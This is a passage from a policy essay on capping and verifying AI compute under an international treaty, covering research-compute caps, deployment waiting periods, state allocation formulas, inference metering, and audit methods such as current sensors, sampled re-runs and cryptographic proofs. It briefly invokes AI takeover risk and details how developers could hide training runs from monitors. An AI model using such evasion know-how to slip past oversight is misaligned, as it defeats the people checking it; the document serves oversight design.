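2. Software and staff classify each job as capabilities or non-capabilities work and convert the GPU-hours to a common unit such as H100-equivalents. They also estimate idle compute, which includes spare chips, chips that are down and new racks that haven't started work.
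3. The company publishes the split, perhaps every two weeks. It explains its methods and likely errors, and describes some 30 non-capabilities projects, drawn at random in proportion to their compute.
4. An outside auditor checks the disclosure. Dean and Larsen think that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%.

Capabilities work includes experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering training data, training itself, and any internal inference used for these purposes. Any job that improves capabilities, however slightly, counts as capabilities work even if it also helps with safety. So the example developer's research agents, which a training cap doesn't cover, would draw on the same allowance as its training runs.

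Dean and Larsen admit that they have no precise definition and that there will be many edge cases. They think the exact line matters little as long as nobody can make large capability gains with compute on the other side of it. That seems right for a company's own planning, but two rival states would probably dispute every edge case.

Customer use doesn't count toward the cap unless the company trains on its customers' conversations or on paraphrases of them. The compute used for those conversations then goes into a separate "trained on" box. In August, the AI Futures Project wanted developers to promise not to train on such data at all. Measuring the compute instead is more lenient, but it gives companies less reason to hide the practice.

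The proposal illustrates the split for an imaginary company, before and after it moves compute out of capabilities work. The chip numbers in the table are based on the assumption that the example service's 234,000 H100-equivalents are the 19% of the developer's chips that serve customers, which puts the developer's total at about 1.2 million.

| Use | Share before | Share after | Chips before | Chips after |
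| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% | 234,000 | 628,000 |
| Customer use that feeds training | 2% | 1% | 25,000 | 12,000 |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% | 49,000 | 135,000 |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% | 788,000 | 234,000 |
| Other research | 4% | 11% | 49,000 | 135,000 |
| Idle | 7% | 7% | 86,000 | 86,000 |

The proposal describes the "trained on" box as part of customer service. But the shares add up to 100% only if the box is separate, and the proposal includes it in its totals for capabilities, which are 66% before and 20% after. The 1% in the second column is the 20% total minus the 19% for research.

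In this example, capabilities work loses 70% of its compute, and customers get 2.7 times as much as before. Compute for other research, which includes safety, also rises. In the economic model of *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, giving safety work more compute delays new capabilities if the compute comes from capabilities research, but not if it comes from customers.

Dean and Larsen want companies to publish these accounts in documents where false statements carry penalties. They would start with the safety framework required by California's frontier AI law, SB 53, and later move the accounts to something like financial disclosures. They warn that executives could still lie, and that staff could hide work from their leaders. A company could also move research to outside firms, or label it as something else, without anyone intending to deceive.

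### How much a 15% cap would slow research

Dean and Larsen recommend a stricter cap than the example split. They roughly estimate that if companies limited capabilities work to 15% of their compute from January 2027, the intelligence explosion would be delayed by a year. They use that term for a period in which AI systems improve their successors ever faster. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the delay to negotiate something more durable, such as MIRI's agreement.

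In the example, a 15% cap still leaves a large company with 185,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% of their top speed, these chips could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in about 38 hours. At 10%, they could run 1.8 million ordinary copies of the model, although the company would need much of the compute for experiments. A research budget of this size can therefore slow a developer, but it can't replace a training cap.

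The percentage cap also loosens as the company buys chips. If a developer's stock grows as fast as the world's, by a factor of 3.3 a year, 15% of next year's stock will equal about half of this year's total stock. Going from 66% to 15% cuts research compute by a factor of 4.4, but growth at that rate would reverse the cut in about 15 months. An absolute limit in H100-equivalents would not rise as the stock grows. *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project's August proposal, lists absolute limits and taxes as alternatives to percentages but bases its own plan on percentages. For a treaty meant to last longer than a year or two, an absolute limit looks better.

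The August plan also used minimums where the November plan uses a maximum. Companies would spend at least 70% of their compute on outside customers and perhaps 25% on safety research, leaving about 5% for capabilities. They would have to publish the code and results of the safety research, apart from approved exceptions, so a company that used this compute for capabilities would bear the whole cost and share the benefit with every competitor. Auditors therefore wouldn't have to tell safety work from capabilities work in each case. The AI Futures Project would start the safety minimum at around 5%, low enough that little would be lost if companies spent all of it on capabilities.

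Unlike a ceiling on research, a floor on customer use would force a company without enough customers to leave chips idle. A floor of 100% amounts to a pause in training. The AI Futures Project notes that even then, companies could generate training data beforehand and use it later, and their engineers would continue to make inference cheaper.

Another reason to limit research as well as training runs is that, if a rule only delays training, developers continue to find better algorithms and save them up. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls this a software overhang. Progress could then come in a burst when regulators approve the next run, and rivals could steal the unused algorithms in the meantime. Under a permanent cap, developers could instead use better algorithms straight away in runs below the limit, so the inference that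 helps to find them matters there too.

Moving chips from research to customers also creates an overhang, because companies could quickly move them back if the treaty collapsed. A company in the example would have 628,000 chips serving customers, 3.4 times its research allowance under a 15% cap. The AI Futures Project expects the overhang to be a bigger problem for international agreements, because they would last longer and more spare compute would build up.

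### A budget on all deployment

A research budget does not limit the second danger, large numbers of copies, and may increase it. In the example, the chips that serve customers could run 2.3 million ordinary copies before the reallocation and about 6.2 million after it.

To limit copies, the treaty would have to cap all inference, including customers' use. A budget of 7.3 × 10^26 FLOP a year would limit the example developer to those 2.3 million copies. An inspector could check compliance from the number of chips the company had and how busy they were, without classifying the work.

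However, the developer would choose which uses to cut, and it would probably cut its own research last. Its research agents use so little compute that customers would bear nearly all of any reduction.

A tax is a softer limit than a fixed budget. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a hard cap on a company's total research compute, a progressive tax on research compute below the cap, and a limit on individual training runs as a backstop. Separately, it would tax the deployment of powerful AI systems by metering their inference, to address mass unemployment. The post reserves hard caps for risks that could arise suddenly, such as misalignment or catastrophic misuse, and taxes for harms that grow gradually with capability. This division is sensible for a treaty too. A tax on inference can rise as AI copies displace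 workers faster, but it can't ensure that there are too few copies to do something irreversible, because someone may be willing to pay it.

### A waiting period with no quantity

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed a limit on research that would not restrict the amount of compute. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. The principles for legislation in the follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, include a speed limit on AI systems improving their successors. A company that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve future frontier models. The suggested wait is 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could extend it substantially (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's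 "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the delay as an experiment. Amodei said the delay could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

A waiting period restricts which model does the research, whereas a budget restricts how much compute the research gets. During the wait, the developer may run as many copies of its previous model as it has chips for. This is why the estimated delays are short:

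| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15% cap on capabilities compute from January 2027 (Dean and Larsen) | Intelligence explosion | about a year |
| 60 to 90 days' wait (Lifland) | AI that fully automates AI research | about 2 months |
| 60 to 90 days' wait (Lifland) | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days' wait (Lifland) | The same two milestones | about 2 and 4 weeks |
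| 60 days' wait (Gould and Bostock) | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 14 days' wait (Gould and Bostock) | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| Starting one pre-training run six weeks late (Lifland) | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |

The last four rows but one come from two sources that aren't independent. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model of how AI progress speeds up, and Lifland works there. Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions, and they generously assume that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Lifland also thinks the figure in the last row is slightly too low.

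Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposal in its current form would not gain the year or two that Amodei hoped for. The 14-day version has drawn harsher criticism. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a case in which six more generations of Claude lead up to the dangerous level. Six 14-day waits would add at most 84 days, and only if research stopped completely during each one.

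An advantage of a waiting period over a fixed percentage is that most of the extra time would come when AI systems are more dangerous, and also more useful for safety research. The AI Futures Project's August proposal included a longer version, in which companies could use only models that had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. Its modelling suggested that this would allow faster progress at low capability levels, and slower progress at high ones, than floors on customer and safety compute. The rule also has a larger effect if progress becomes very fast, because nine months then covers more improvement.

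Restricting a developer's internal use of a new model isn't much easier to check than a research budget, because both require largely the same accounting. According to Lifland's post on disclosures, an auditor would have to establish that no internal job runs the restricted model, that customers with access to it don't do research that gets back to the developer, and that the developer doesn't use another company's newer model instead. The auditor would also have to account for all the company's compute, since any unseen chips could be running the new model.

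In the LessWrong post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), Lifland and Dean rate a cap on AI R&D compute as about as good as a waiting period or slightly better, and they prefer both together if politics allows. The R&D cap would slow research immediately, and the waiting period would matter more later. For a treaty with a training cap, I would add the R&D cap first, because it limits how much inference goes into the next model and a waiting period does not.

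### Dividing a budget between states

There seems to be no developed proposal for dividing inference compute between states. MIRI's draft leaves inference unrestricted. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a 2029 deal between the United States and China that makes all AI research public, so that dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier, though public research is of limited use to a country without the chips to apply it.

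The nearest precedent is the AI Diffusion Framework, an American export rule issued in January 2025 and since rescinded. It sorted countries into tiers and limited the chips that many of them could buy. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* criticises the framework for splitting the European Union's single market between tiers, and for ratios and chip caps that in some cases defied market logic and risked becoming obsolete. The United States also set the limits alone, mainly to keep chips from China, whereas a treaty would need limits that the countries subject to them could accept.

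Three simple rules, or keys, could divide a budget among states: an equal share for each state, a share in proportion to population, and a share in proportion to the chips each state already has. The table applies them to a budget equal to the present world stock of 17.1 million H100-equivalents, with 193 states and 8.2 billion people. The figure for the existing US stock is based on Carnegie Endowment (2026), which reports that almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025. China's 11% comes from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, not AI 2027's forecast of the same name.

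| State | Equal shares | By population | By existing stock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 89,000 | 710,000 | 12.8 million |
| China | 89,000 | 2.9 million | 1.9 million |
| 100 million people, no AI chips | 89,000 | 209,000 | 0 |
| 1 million people, no AI chips | 89,000 | 2,100 | 0 |

If every state got an equal share, each could run a service that gives about 380 million ordinary answers a day, using the example's numbers. In a country of a million people, that would be 380 answers a day for each person, far more than such a small state could use. In India, it would be one answer every four days for each person.

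Dividing the budget by population would give each person the same allowance of nine answers a day. But no American government is likely to agree to this, because the United States would have to switch off about 19 of every 20 of its chips unless it could buy allowances from others.

Dividing the total inference budget in proportion to each country's existing compute is attractive mainly because the United States would give up nothing, but it would also make the present gap permanent. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI compute as China. He argues that this increasingly gives it an advantage in speed and manpower, since more compute can run more AI researchers, experiments and AI workers. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that China won't agree to a deal that leaves it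 in second place for good, and that the United States should be ready to threaten to restrict trade to get a mutual deal.

A percentage cap on companies, such as the 15% limit on capabilities work, allocates compute in proportion to existing stocks. If both countries applied it, each could use 15% of its compute for capabilities work, and the ratio between them would stay at nine to one.

Negotiators would also have to agree on how to measure the stock. Parrack's ratio and China's 11% can't both be right in the same unit, because nine times 11% is 99% of the world's AI compute, leaving only 1% for China. The 11% measures electrical power, and China's chips probably do less work per watt, so its share of total FLOP would be smaller. Negotiators would also have to choose between location and ownership. The Carnegie figure covers clusters on American soil, while Europe 2031 uses data on who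 owns the chips. Depending on that choice, an American company's data centre in Malaysia could count toward either country's allowance.

The base year matters just as much when the stock grows 3.3-fold a year. Europe 2031 projects that China's share will reach about 15% by 2031, with 5% for Europe and 11% for the rest of the world outside the United States. China would therefore gain from a later base year. But a future base year would reward every state for buying chips before then.

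### Countries with few chips

An allowance lets a country use compute but doesn't supply the chips, so a country without any must buy them, rent them abroad or sell the allowance. According to the World Bank, the United States had 200 times as many secure internet servers per person in 2024 as a typical middle-income country and 20,000 times as many as low-income countries. These servers are a rough stand-in for computing capacity in general. Most of the low-income countries' allowance would go unused for years unless they could trade it.

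If poorer countries could sell their inference budgets, American companies would buy most of them, and computing power would stay about where it is now. The treaty would then move money to poorer countries rather than compute. Those countries might well prefer that, but the treaty's drafters should expect it.

A formula that combined two criteria would be easier for states to agree on. If the treaty divided 90% of the budget by existing chip stock and 10% by population, the United States would keep about 11.6 million of its 12.8 million H100-equivalents. A country of 100 million people with no chips would be entitled to about 21,000, enough for almost one ordinary answer per person a day. The population share could grow a little each year, which would also give China some chance to narrow the gap with the United States.

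For countries with few chips, what the budget covers may matter more than the formula for dividing it. Their people mostly use AI services that run abroad. If the budget covered all inference and the host state held the allowance, every answer to a user in Nairobi would count against, say, the American allowance, and host states would have a reason to serve their own citizens first. Counting the answer against the user's country would avoid that, but a country with a small allowance could then lose access to services it has today. A budget that covered only capabilities research would not restrict these users, and their governments would give up almost nothing, since few of these countries have developers near the frontier.

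A state budget also leaves open how the state divides its share among its own developers. Parrack discusses the objection that China might pool its compute while the United States couldn't. If China put 15% of its 1.9 million H100-equivalents into a single research project, the project would have about 280,000, about 50% more than the example developer's 185,000. Limiting each developer as well as the state would prevent this. Military use is harder to cover, because governments will probably ask for an exemption, and a military laboratory can do the same research on the same chips.

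## Metering inference and checking the figures

Any limit on inference needs somebody to measure it, whether it applies to one answer, one running system or a company's yearly total. Inspectors have to find the chips, choose a unit, tell inference from training, connect the work to a system or a user, and check the operator's figures. A training cap involves the same steps, but a training run is one large job, while a public service handles billions of small ones. With the example's numbers, the two compare as follows:

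| | Training run at the cap, over 100 days | The example service, over a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips to find | 2,900 H100s, closely linked | 234,000 H100s, in groups as small as eight |
| Power | 4.6 megawatts at one site | 370 megawatts over any number of sites |
| Jobs to count | 1 | 365 billion answers |
| Parties involved | One developer | The provider and all its customers |
| Material to inspect | Code and training data | Users' questions and the model's replies |

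The chip counts assume that chips reach 40% of their top speed in training and 10% in inference. The power figures assume 1.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, the ratio at the largest AI data centre known to Epoch AI.

### Finding the chips

That data centre, Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and can draw 1.1 gigawatts. A site of that size is very hard to hide. The *Epoch impact report 2025* explains that Epoch AI tracks the construction of large data centres through satellite and permit data. A training run at the example cap is harder to spot, because its 4.6 megawatts would show up on an electricity bill but probably not in a satellite picture.

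Scher and colleagues would combine supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, electricity data, state intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a suspected site at short notice. They would also track all new AI chips, which is feasible because so few companies can make them.

Tracking chips from the factory works as well for inference as for training, because the chips are the same. The number of chips a country has limits how much inference it can do, wherever it keeps them. Rough national figures are already public. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China.

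The rest of the scheme suits training better than inference. Scher and colleagues would ban clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take years to train a large model, but even at 10% of their top speed they could run about 160 copies of the example model, or give 68,000 ordinary answers a day. The whole example service would fit on about 14,600 such clusters. The MIRI draft leaves inference unrestricted, so this isn't a flaw there, but if a treaty limited inference and copied the 16-chip rule, a great deal of inference could go unmeasured.

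Operators can also spread inference even more thinly. Ansari describes networks that split a single request among computers with different owners, sometimes in different countries. Frontier models have so far needed closely linked chips, but mixture-of-experts models are easier to spread out because they exchange less data for each request. Some smaller models run on private computers, which a register of data-centre chips would not cover.

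### Choosing a unit

A treaty could count inference in FLOP, tokens, chip-hours or energy. The table gives one day of the example service in each unit:

| Unit | One day of the service | Main source of error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FLOP | 2 × 10^24, for writing alone | Reading input, which can multiply the figure by nine or more for agents |
| Tokens | 10^13 written | The size of the model, and how much earlier text it reuses |
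| Chip-hours | 5.6 million H100-hours | How busy the chips are |
| Energy | 8.8 gigawatt-hours | How efficient the chips and cooling are |

FLOP is the measure most closely tied to the exchange rate between training and inference, but inspectors would usually have to calculate the FLOP count. They could do this from the number of tokens and the size of the model, or from chip-hours and an estimate of how busy the chips were.

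The second method is becoming less reliable, because newer chips have improved more at inference than their rated speed suggests. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips using Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and the connections between chips as well as FLOP/s. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026) applies the index to chip sales. Capacity for agentic inference, in which agents work through many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power, measured in 8-bit operations, grew only 2.6-fold.

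A budget in rated FLOP/s would therefore have allowed about 1.8 times as much agentic inference at the end of that year as at the start. If the gap persisted for three years, the factor would be about 5.5. Counting the operations that chips actually perform would avoid this, because a token takes the same number of operations on any chip, and newer chips are faster only because they spend less time waiting for data.

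This also affects how different chips are converted into H100-equivalents. Dean and Larsen would have companies publish their conversion ratios, which is sensible, but a ratio that fits training will be too low for inference on many newer chips. A treaty could give each chip two ratings, but it would then need a rule for which one applies when a company moves chips between training and inference.

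Tokens are the easiest unit to collect because the four providers that Ansari surveyed (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon) already meter them in every request. But the compute needed per token can vary widely. Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta, uses about 17 billion parameters per token, a sixth of the example model's 100 billion.

Reused text also makes a large difference to compute. An agent rereads the same instructions and notes at nearly every step, so a service stores the intermediate results of reading them in a cache. The research firm SemiAnalysis describes this reuse as extremely high in agentic work. Suppose an agent reads 80,000 tokens and writes 10,000. Without a cache, the service processes all 90,000 tokens. If 90% of the input is cached, it processes only 18,000, so the compute behind the same token total can differ fivefold. Anthropic, for one, already records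 cached tokens separately, so a treaty could leave them out or count them at a lower rate.

An electricity meter outside the building is harder to falsify than a software log, and it reveals nothing about users. But chip efficiency changes with every generation, so energy is better for checking a compute total than for defining one. Energy also can't yet be used to check single answers, since Ansari found no provider that reports energy per request.

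The unit for metering inference should probably depend on the rule. Chip-hours, weighted by how well each chip performs inference, would suit a company's total compute budget. For a limit on one answer, uncached tokens multiplied by the model's FLOP per token would be better, and the provider would have to register the number of active parameters in each model.

### Telling inference from training

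Inspectors can enforce a rule that treats training and inference differently only if they know which of the two a chip is doing. Scher and colleagues start from this requirement in their proposal for chip monitoring. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips while the coalition develops tamper-resistant mechanisms inside them. These mechanisms would allow more kinds of work with fewer intrusive visits.

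One promising method measures the electric current a GPU draws. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded a GPU's current over 23.4 hours of idling, training and inference. A Rogowski coil, a loop of wire around the cable, sensed changes in the current, so the method needs no access to the operator's software. Kimpson then fitted a statistical model only to the permitted work, idling and inference, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. Inspectors using this method wouldn't need examples of forbidden training.

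The model flagged at least 99.9% of time windows containing training, even when Kimpson used any of five strategies to disguise it. As a continuous monitor, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. That is a good rate for one chip, but it would produce about 27,000 false alarms an hour across the example service's chips. Inspectors would have to look for many chips raising alarms at once, which should work for a large training run and less well for a small one.

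The method also relies on a clean initial recording. When Kimpson left idling out of the recording, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of later idle time, so inspectors would notice the problem immediately. A recording that secretly included training was worse, because the monitor could then miss hidden training without raising any alarm on declared work. Inspectors would therefore have to control what the chips ran during the recording.

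A more basic difficulty is that modern training includes a lot of inference. In reinforcement learning, the model writes practice answers, called rollouts, before the developer adjusts its parameters. Dean and Larsen classify these rollouts as internal inference, together with evaluations and the company's own coding agents. A chip does much the same work to write a practice answer as to write a customer's answer.

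The example developer uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP to generate text and 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train on the best tenth of it. A current monitor would probably classify about 77% of this compute as ordinary inference, though the European Commission's convention counts all of it as training. A monitor that detected only parameter updates would therefore record less than a quarter of the compute the cap covers, and inspectors would have to trace where the text went to find the rest.

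Limits on the links between chips get around the classification problem because they hinder large training runs whatever the operator calls the work. Inspectors at a monitored site could check the cabling without seeing any user's text. Ansari warns that newer training methods need much less communication between chips, so a link limit that prevents large training runs today may not do so for long. Link limits also don't help measure inference, since small, separate groups of chips can each run a model.

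### Connecting inference to a system or a user

Attributing a training run is fairly simple, since it has one developer and produces one model. In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre proposes that an American agency keep a database of training runs above 10^25 FLOP. That database would be short, whereas a similar one for inference would gain a billion entries a day from the example service alone.

Providers already keep much of this information, but for their own purposes. All four companies in Ansari's survey identify the account behind each request and can trace requests afterwards. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default. Google keeps its logs for 90 days in most cases and 60 days for designated models, including some of Anthropic's most capable. If a treaty limited the compute an operator could use for one project over 30 days, OpenAI would by default be deleting the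 first day's logs when inspectors began adding up the total.

State budgets also require each answer to be assigned a location. According to Ansari, the providers' records show which region received or routed a request, not which hardware processed it. A user in one country may send a question to a company based in a second, whose data centre is in a third. To check a state's total budget, inspectors would have to compare routing records with the electricity use and chip counts at each site.

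Inspectors checking a limit on a whole system need to know which agents worked together. Dean and Larsen's log links agents and research jobs in both directions, so an auditor could use it to add up the compute of a project that ran as hundreds of separate sessions.

Cryptographic signatures could make such links harder to forge. Anthropic and Google already sign parts of a model's reasoning, and Google also signs the model's requests to outside tools, so that each company can later confirm that its own model produced them. Ansari rates these signatures as the most robust of the 20 mechanisms in the survey. However, only the provider can verify them at present, so a treaty inspector would have to trust the company under inspection.

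### Checking the declared total

According to Lifland, an auditor of a company's compute must establish that the compute they can see matches the company's account of it, and that the company has no compute they can't see. Chip tracking and electricity data mostly address the second point. For the first, the auditor can start from the provider's logs, but needs a way to test whether they are accurate.

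Inspectors can test a provider's figures by rerunning some of the work. The provider gives them the input, the output and the random numbers the model used to choose its tokens, and they check whether the declared model would have written the same text. Some tokens will differ even if the declared model wrote the text, because chips round numbers slightly differently. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* discusses prototypes in which about 1% of tokens differ. The commenter argues that this rate applies within each answer, so an answer from a different model would stand out by having many more mismatches. At that rate, a 10,000-token answer from the declared model should have around 100 mismatches, and rarely more than 130 if the mismatches are independent.

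Checking a sample takes very little compute. If 0.1% of the logged answers are false, the chance that 3,000 random answers include at least one of them is

1 − 0.999^3,000 ≈ 95%

Re-running part of the work is the only step at which inference is easier to check than training. Excluding the compute for reading the input, re-running 3,000 ordinary answers takes 6 × 10^18 FLOP, or three millionths of what the example service uses in a day. Repeating even 1% of the capped training run would take 10^23 FLOP.

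The result also depends on how inspectors draw the sample. If one of a day's billion answers used a million times the ordinary compute, a random sample of 3,000 answers would almost certainly miss it. But that answer would account for about 0.1% of the day's tokens, so inspectors who drew 3,000 tokens at random and re-ran the passage around each would have the same 95% chance of hitting it. An accurate log would then show that the passage belonged to an answer of ten billion tokens. Any treaty with a per-answer limit should therefore require inspectors to sample by tokens.

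Secure hardware could replace some of this re-running. In a trusted execution environment, the chip isolates a computation from the operator's other software and signs a statement of which model and code it used. Google sells cloud computers with this feature, and Nvidia has documented it for its H100 and B200 chips. However, Ansari found that none of the four providers offers it as part of its AI service. Ansari thinks they could add it within two or three years if a regulator required it, because the main obstacle is the lack of a commercial reason to do so.

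Cryptographic proofs let inspectors check which model wrote a reply without trusting the provider's chip. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the model's parameters without revealing them. For each reply, the provider then produces a proof that the committed model generated it. Such proofs could be one of several tools for verifying limits on the pace of AI development, according to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026).

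Anthropic and its academic and industry collaborators have built a provable inference prototype called FlashProve, but the main obstacle is the GPU time it needs. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that proving the replies of Llama 4 Maverick took about 72 times as much GPU time as generating them, and about 94 times under the heaviest load. At the lower ratio, proving every answer from the example service would take nearly 17 million H100-equivalents, about as many as exist. Proving one answer in a thousand would add only 7% to the service's chips.

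Checking the proofs is much easier. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and a single processor thread checks it in about 21 seconds. An inspectorate could check a million of these a day with fewer than 250 threads. The provider also has to spend about 39 minutes preparing each model, and each preparation covers roughly 16 million requests. One preparation would last the example service 23 minutes if it proved every answer, or 16 days if it proved one in a thousand. FlashProve has three versions (the paper, the formal protocol and the running code), and Anthropic doesn't promise that they agree in every detail, so a treaty body would have to examine them first.

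Proofs, signed statements and re-run samples can show that a provider did at least the work it declared, but to enforce a cap, inspectors need to know that it did no more. These methods would be much better suited to checking the AI Futures Project's minimum share of compute for customers, because a company would then want to prove as much inference as it could.

To check a maximum, inspectors have to compare the verified work with what the chips could have done, which is difficult when they are unsure how busy the chips are. If the example service declares that its chips run at 10% of their top speed but they run at 13%, it performs an extra 6 × 10^23 FLOP a day, enough to equal the entire training cap in 17 days. A treaty would need measurements of how busy the chips are, from current sensors or from the chips themselves, as well as a count of the chips.

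| Method | Maturity | What inspectors learn about users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Provider logs | In daily use for billing and abuse monitoring | Account, time and token counts, and often the full text |
| Current and power sensors | Tested on GPU recordings; no provider reports energy per request | Nothing |
| Limits on links between chips | Partly possible on existing chips | Nothing |
| Re-running a sample | Prototypes | The full text of the sampled answers, unless secure hardware does the checking |
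| Secure hardware | On sale, but not as part of the main AI services | Little beyond which model and code ran |
| Cryptographic proofs | Prototype, at 72 or more times the compute | Little beyond which model wrote a reply |

### Mislabelled work and the margin of error

Ansari's September 2026 survey covers 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference, including most of those in the table. For 15 of them, at least one large provider already sells or uses the necessary building blocks. Two more need about two to three years of work, and two, including cryptographic proofs, need perhaps five to ten. The last, measuring energy for each request, is speculative. Anthropic published FlashProve two months later, so proofs may be ready sooner than the survey estimates. However, FlashProve's 72-fold compute requirement is still far too high for everyday use.

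These ratings describe whether the technology exists, and the results change when someone tries to defeat it. Ansari judged 13 of the 20 mechanisms adequate against an unskilled user who breaks the rules, six against a moderately capable one, and three against a user with a state's resources. Against a highly capable state that runs the models itself, secure hardware, signatures on an agent's steps, and rate limits gave partial protection, and the other 17 were inadequate. Most of those 17 rely on a provider that reports honestly, and a state with its own data centres can do without one.

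That finding is serious for a treaty because its most important parties are such states. But Ansari rated each mechanism on its own, mostly as commercial providers offer it today, and none of the 20 is a visit by foreign inspectors. Physical access to the chips, as in MIRI's draft, would partly make up for the weakness. The ratings are also one person's judgement, although a second rater reviewed seven of the mechanisms, agreed on five and was one step more cautious about the other two.

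Even with inspectors on site, the main remaining weakness is mislabelled work. Sensors and proofs can confirm that inference took place, but not what it was for, and Dean and Larsen's proposal depends on knowing that. They list at least seven ways a company could mislead its auditors, and are most concerned about research done on other companies' compute and research given the wrong label. They judge that basic logging and auditing wouldn't be robust enough against companies with a strong reason to cheat.

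Dean and Larsen estimate a 6% error, even under heavy pressure, once auditors have taken additional measures. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, the error would be about 74,000 H100-equivalents for the example developer, which has 1.2 million. That is 40% of what a 15% cap on capabilities research would allow, and enough for a training run of 10^25 FLOP in about four days. If it means 6% of the research allowance, the error would be only about 11,000 chips. A treaty would have to specify which error is acceptable. Dean and Larsen published quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and they write that they aren't very confident in any given detail, so the 6% is better treated as a target than as a measured error rate.

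The sampling in their audit is more reliable than the project descriptions. Suppose the developer hides a training run of 10^25 FLOP among its non-capabilities research, using 2,900 of that category's 135,000 chips for 100 days. Each fortnightly sample of 30 projects has a 48% chance of including the run, and seven samples together have a 99% chance. But the developer writes the descriptions, so the run could be sampled and still pass unless an auditor can examine the underlying code and data.

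Splitting up or altering work to avoid regulation is also called compute structuring. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist develop a detection method based on what cloud providers could realistically observe. Their result is encouraging for cloud providers that want to monitor their customers, but less so for a treaty, because inspectors would be monitoring the data centre's owner, who controls what they see.

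None of this is ready for a treaty now. David (in Somerville) (2026), who disclaims any expertise, reviews the field in *Recent work on AI workload verification* and plausibly concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that better tools would later let the data centres reopen. This might be a temporary problem for a training cap that leaves inference alone, but the first version of a limit on inference could do little more than count chips.

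### Users' privacy and open-weight models

Inspecting a training run exposes a developer's secrets, and inspecting inference can also expose what people ask. Ansari considers monitoring individual requests more like surveilling communications than like financial reporting, and notes that it is unsettled whether European and American privacy laws would allow enough of it for effective enforcement. Even a log of which groups of parameters a mixture-of-experts model used to answer a request would give some idea of whether the user wanted code, factual answers or long reasoning, though providers don't share such logs at present.

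Some business customers already have agreements under which the provider keeps none of their text. In Dean and Larsen's system, the log for these customers would contain the account, model and token count, but no transcript. Auditors could add up the compute but couldn't read the conversations to check whether they were research for the developer. A treaty would have to ban these agreements, accept the blind spot, or require secure hardware in which a program examined the text and gave inspectors only the result. The last option seems best, but two rival states would have to agree on the program.

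A total budget in chip-hours avoids most of this, since inspectors don't need to read users' requests or answers. If the rule depends on the purpose of an answer, or on whether a thousand requests concerned the same problem, inspectors or a program must read some of them. One drawback of a more precise rule is therefore that users lose some privacy.

When someone runs an open-weight model, there may be no provider, account or log to check, which leaves only control of the hardware. Under MIRI's limit, that control begins above 16 H100-equivalents. A group running 16 chips at 10% of top speed could use a million times the ordinary compute on one answer in about 15 days, drawing about 25 kilowatts. Detecting this would take a tip-off or a much lower limit on chips, which would require more inspections.

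## Weighing what inference limits take from users

Limits on inference would reduce users' privacy somewhat, and some people would also get fewer or worse answers from AI. Who those people are would depend on how companies divide the remaining compute.

### A one-time cost and a cost per answer

The example developer trains its model once, with 10^25 FLOP. That is about 2.7 × 10^13 FLOP for each of the 365 billion answers the model writes in a year, or 1.4% of the 2 × 10^15 FLOP it takes to write one. If twice as many people used the service, the training compute per answer would halve and nobody's answers would get worse. Total inference compute would double, because every answer needs its own operations.

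If a treaty halved the service's inference compute, the company could give users 500 million answers a day instead of a billion, or keep giving a billion but cut each from 10,000 tokens to 5,000. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls compute the de facto "currency" of access to language models, since many companies charge by the token.

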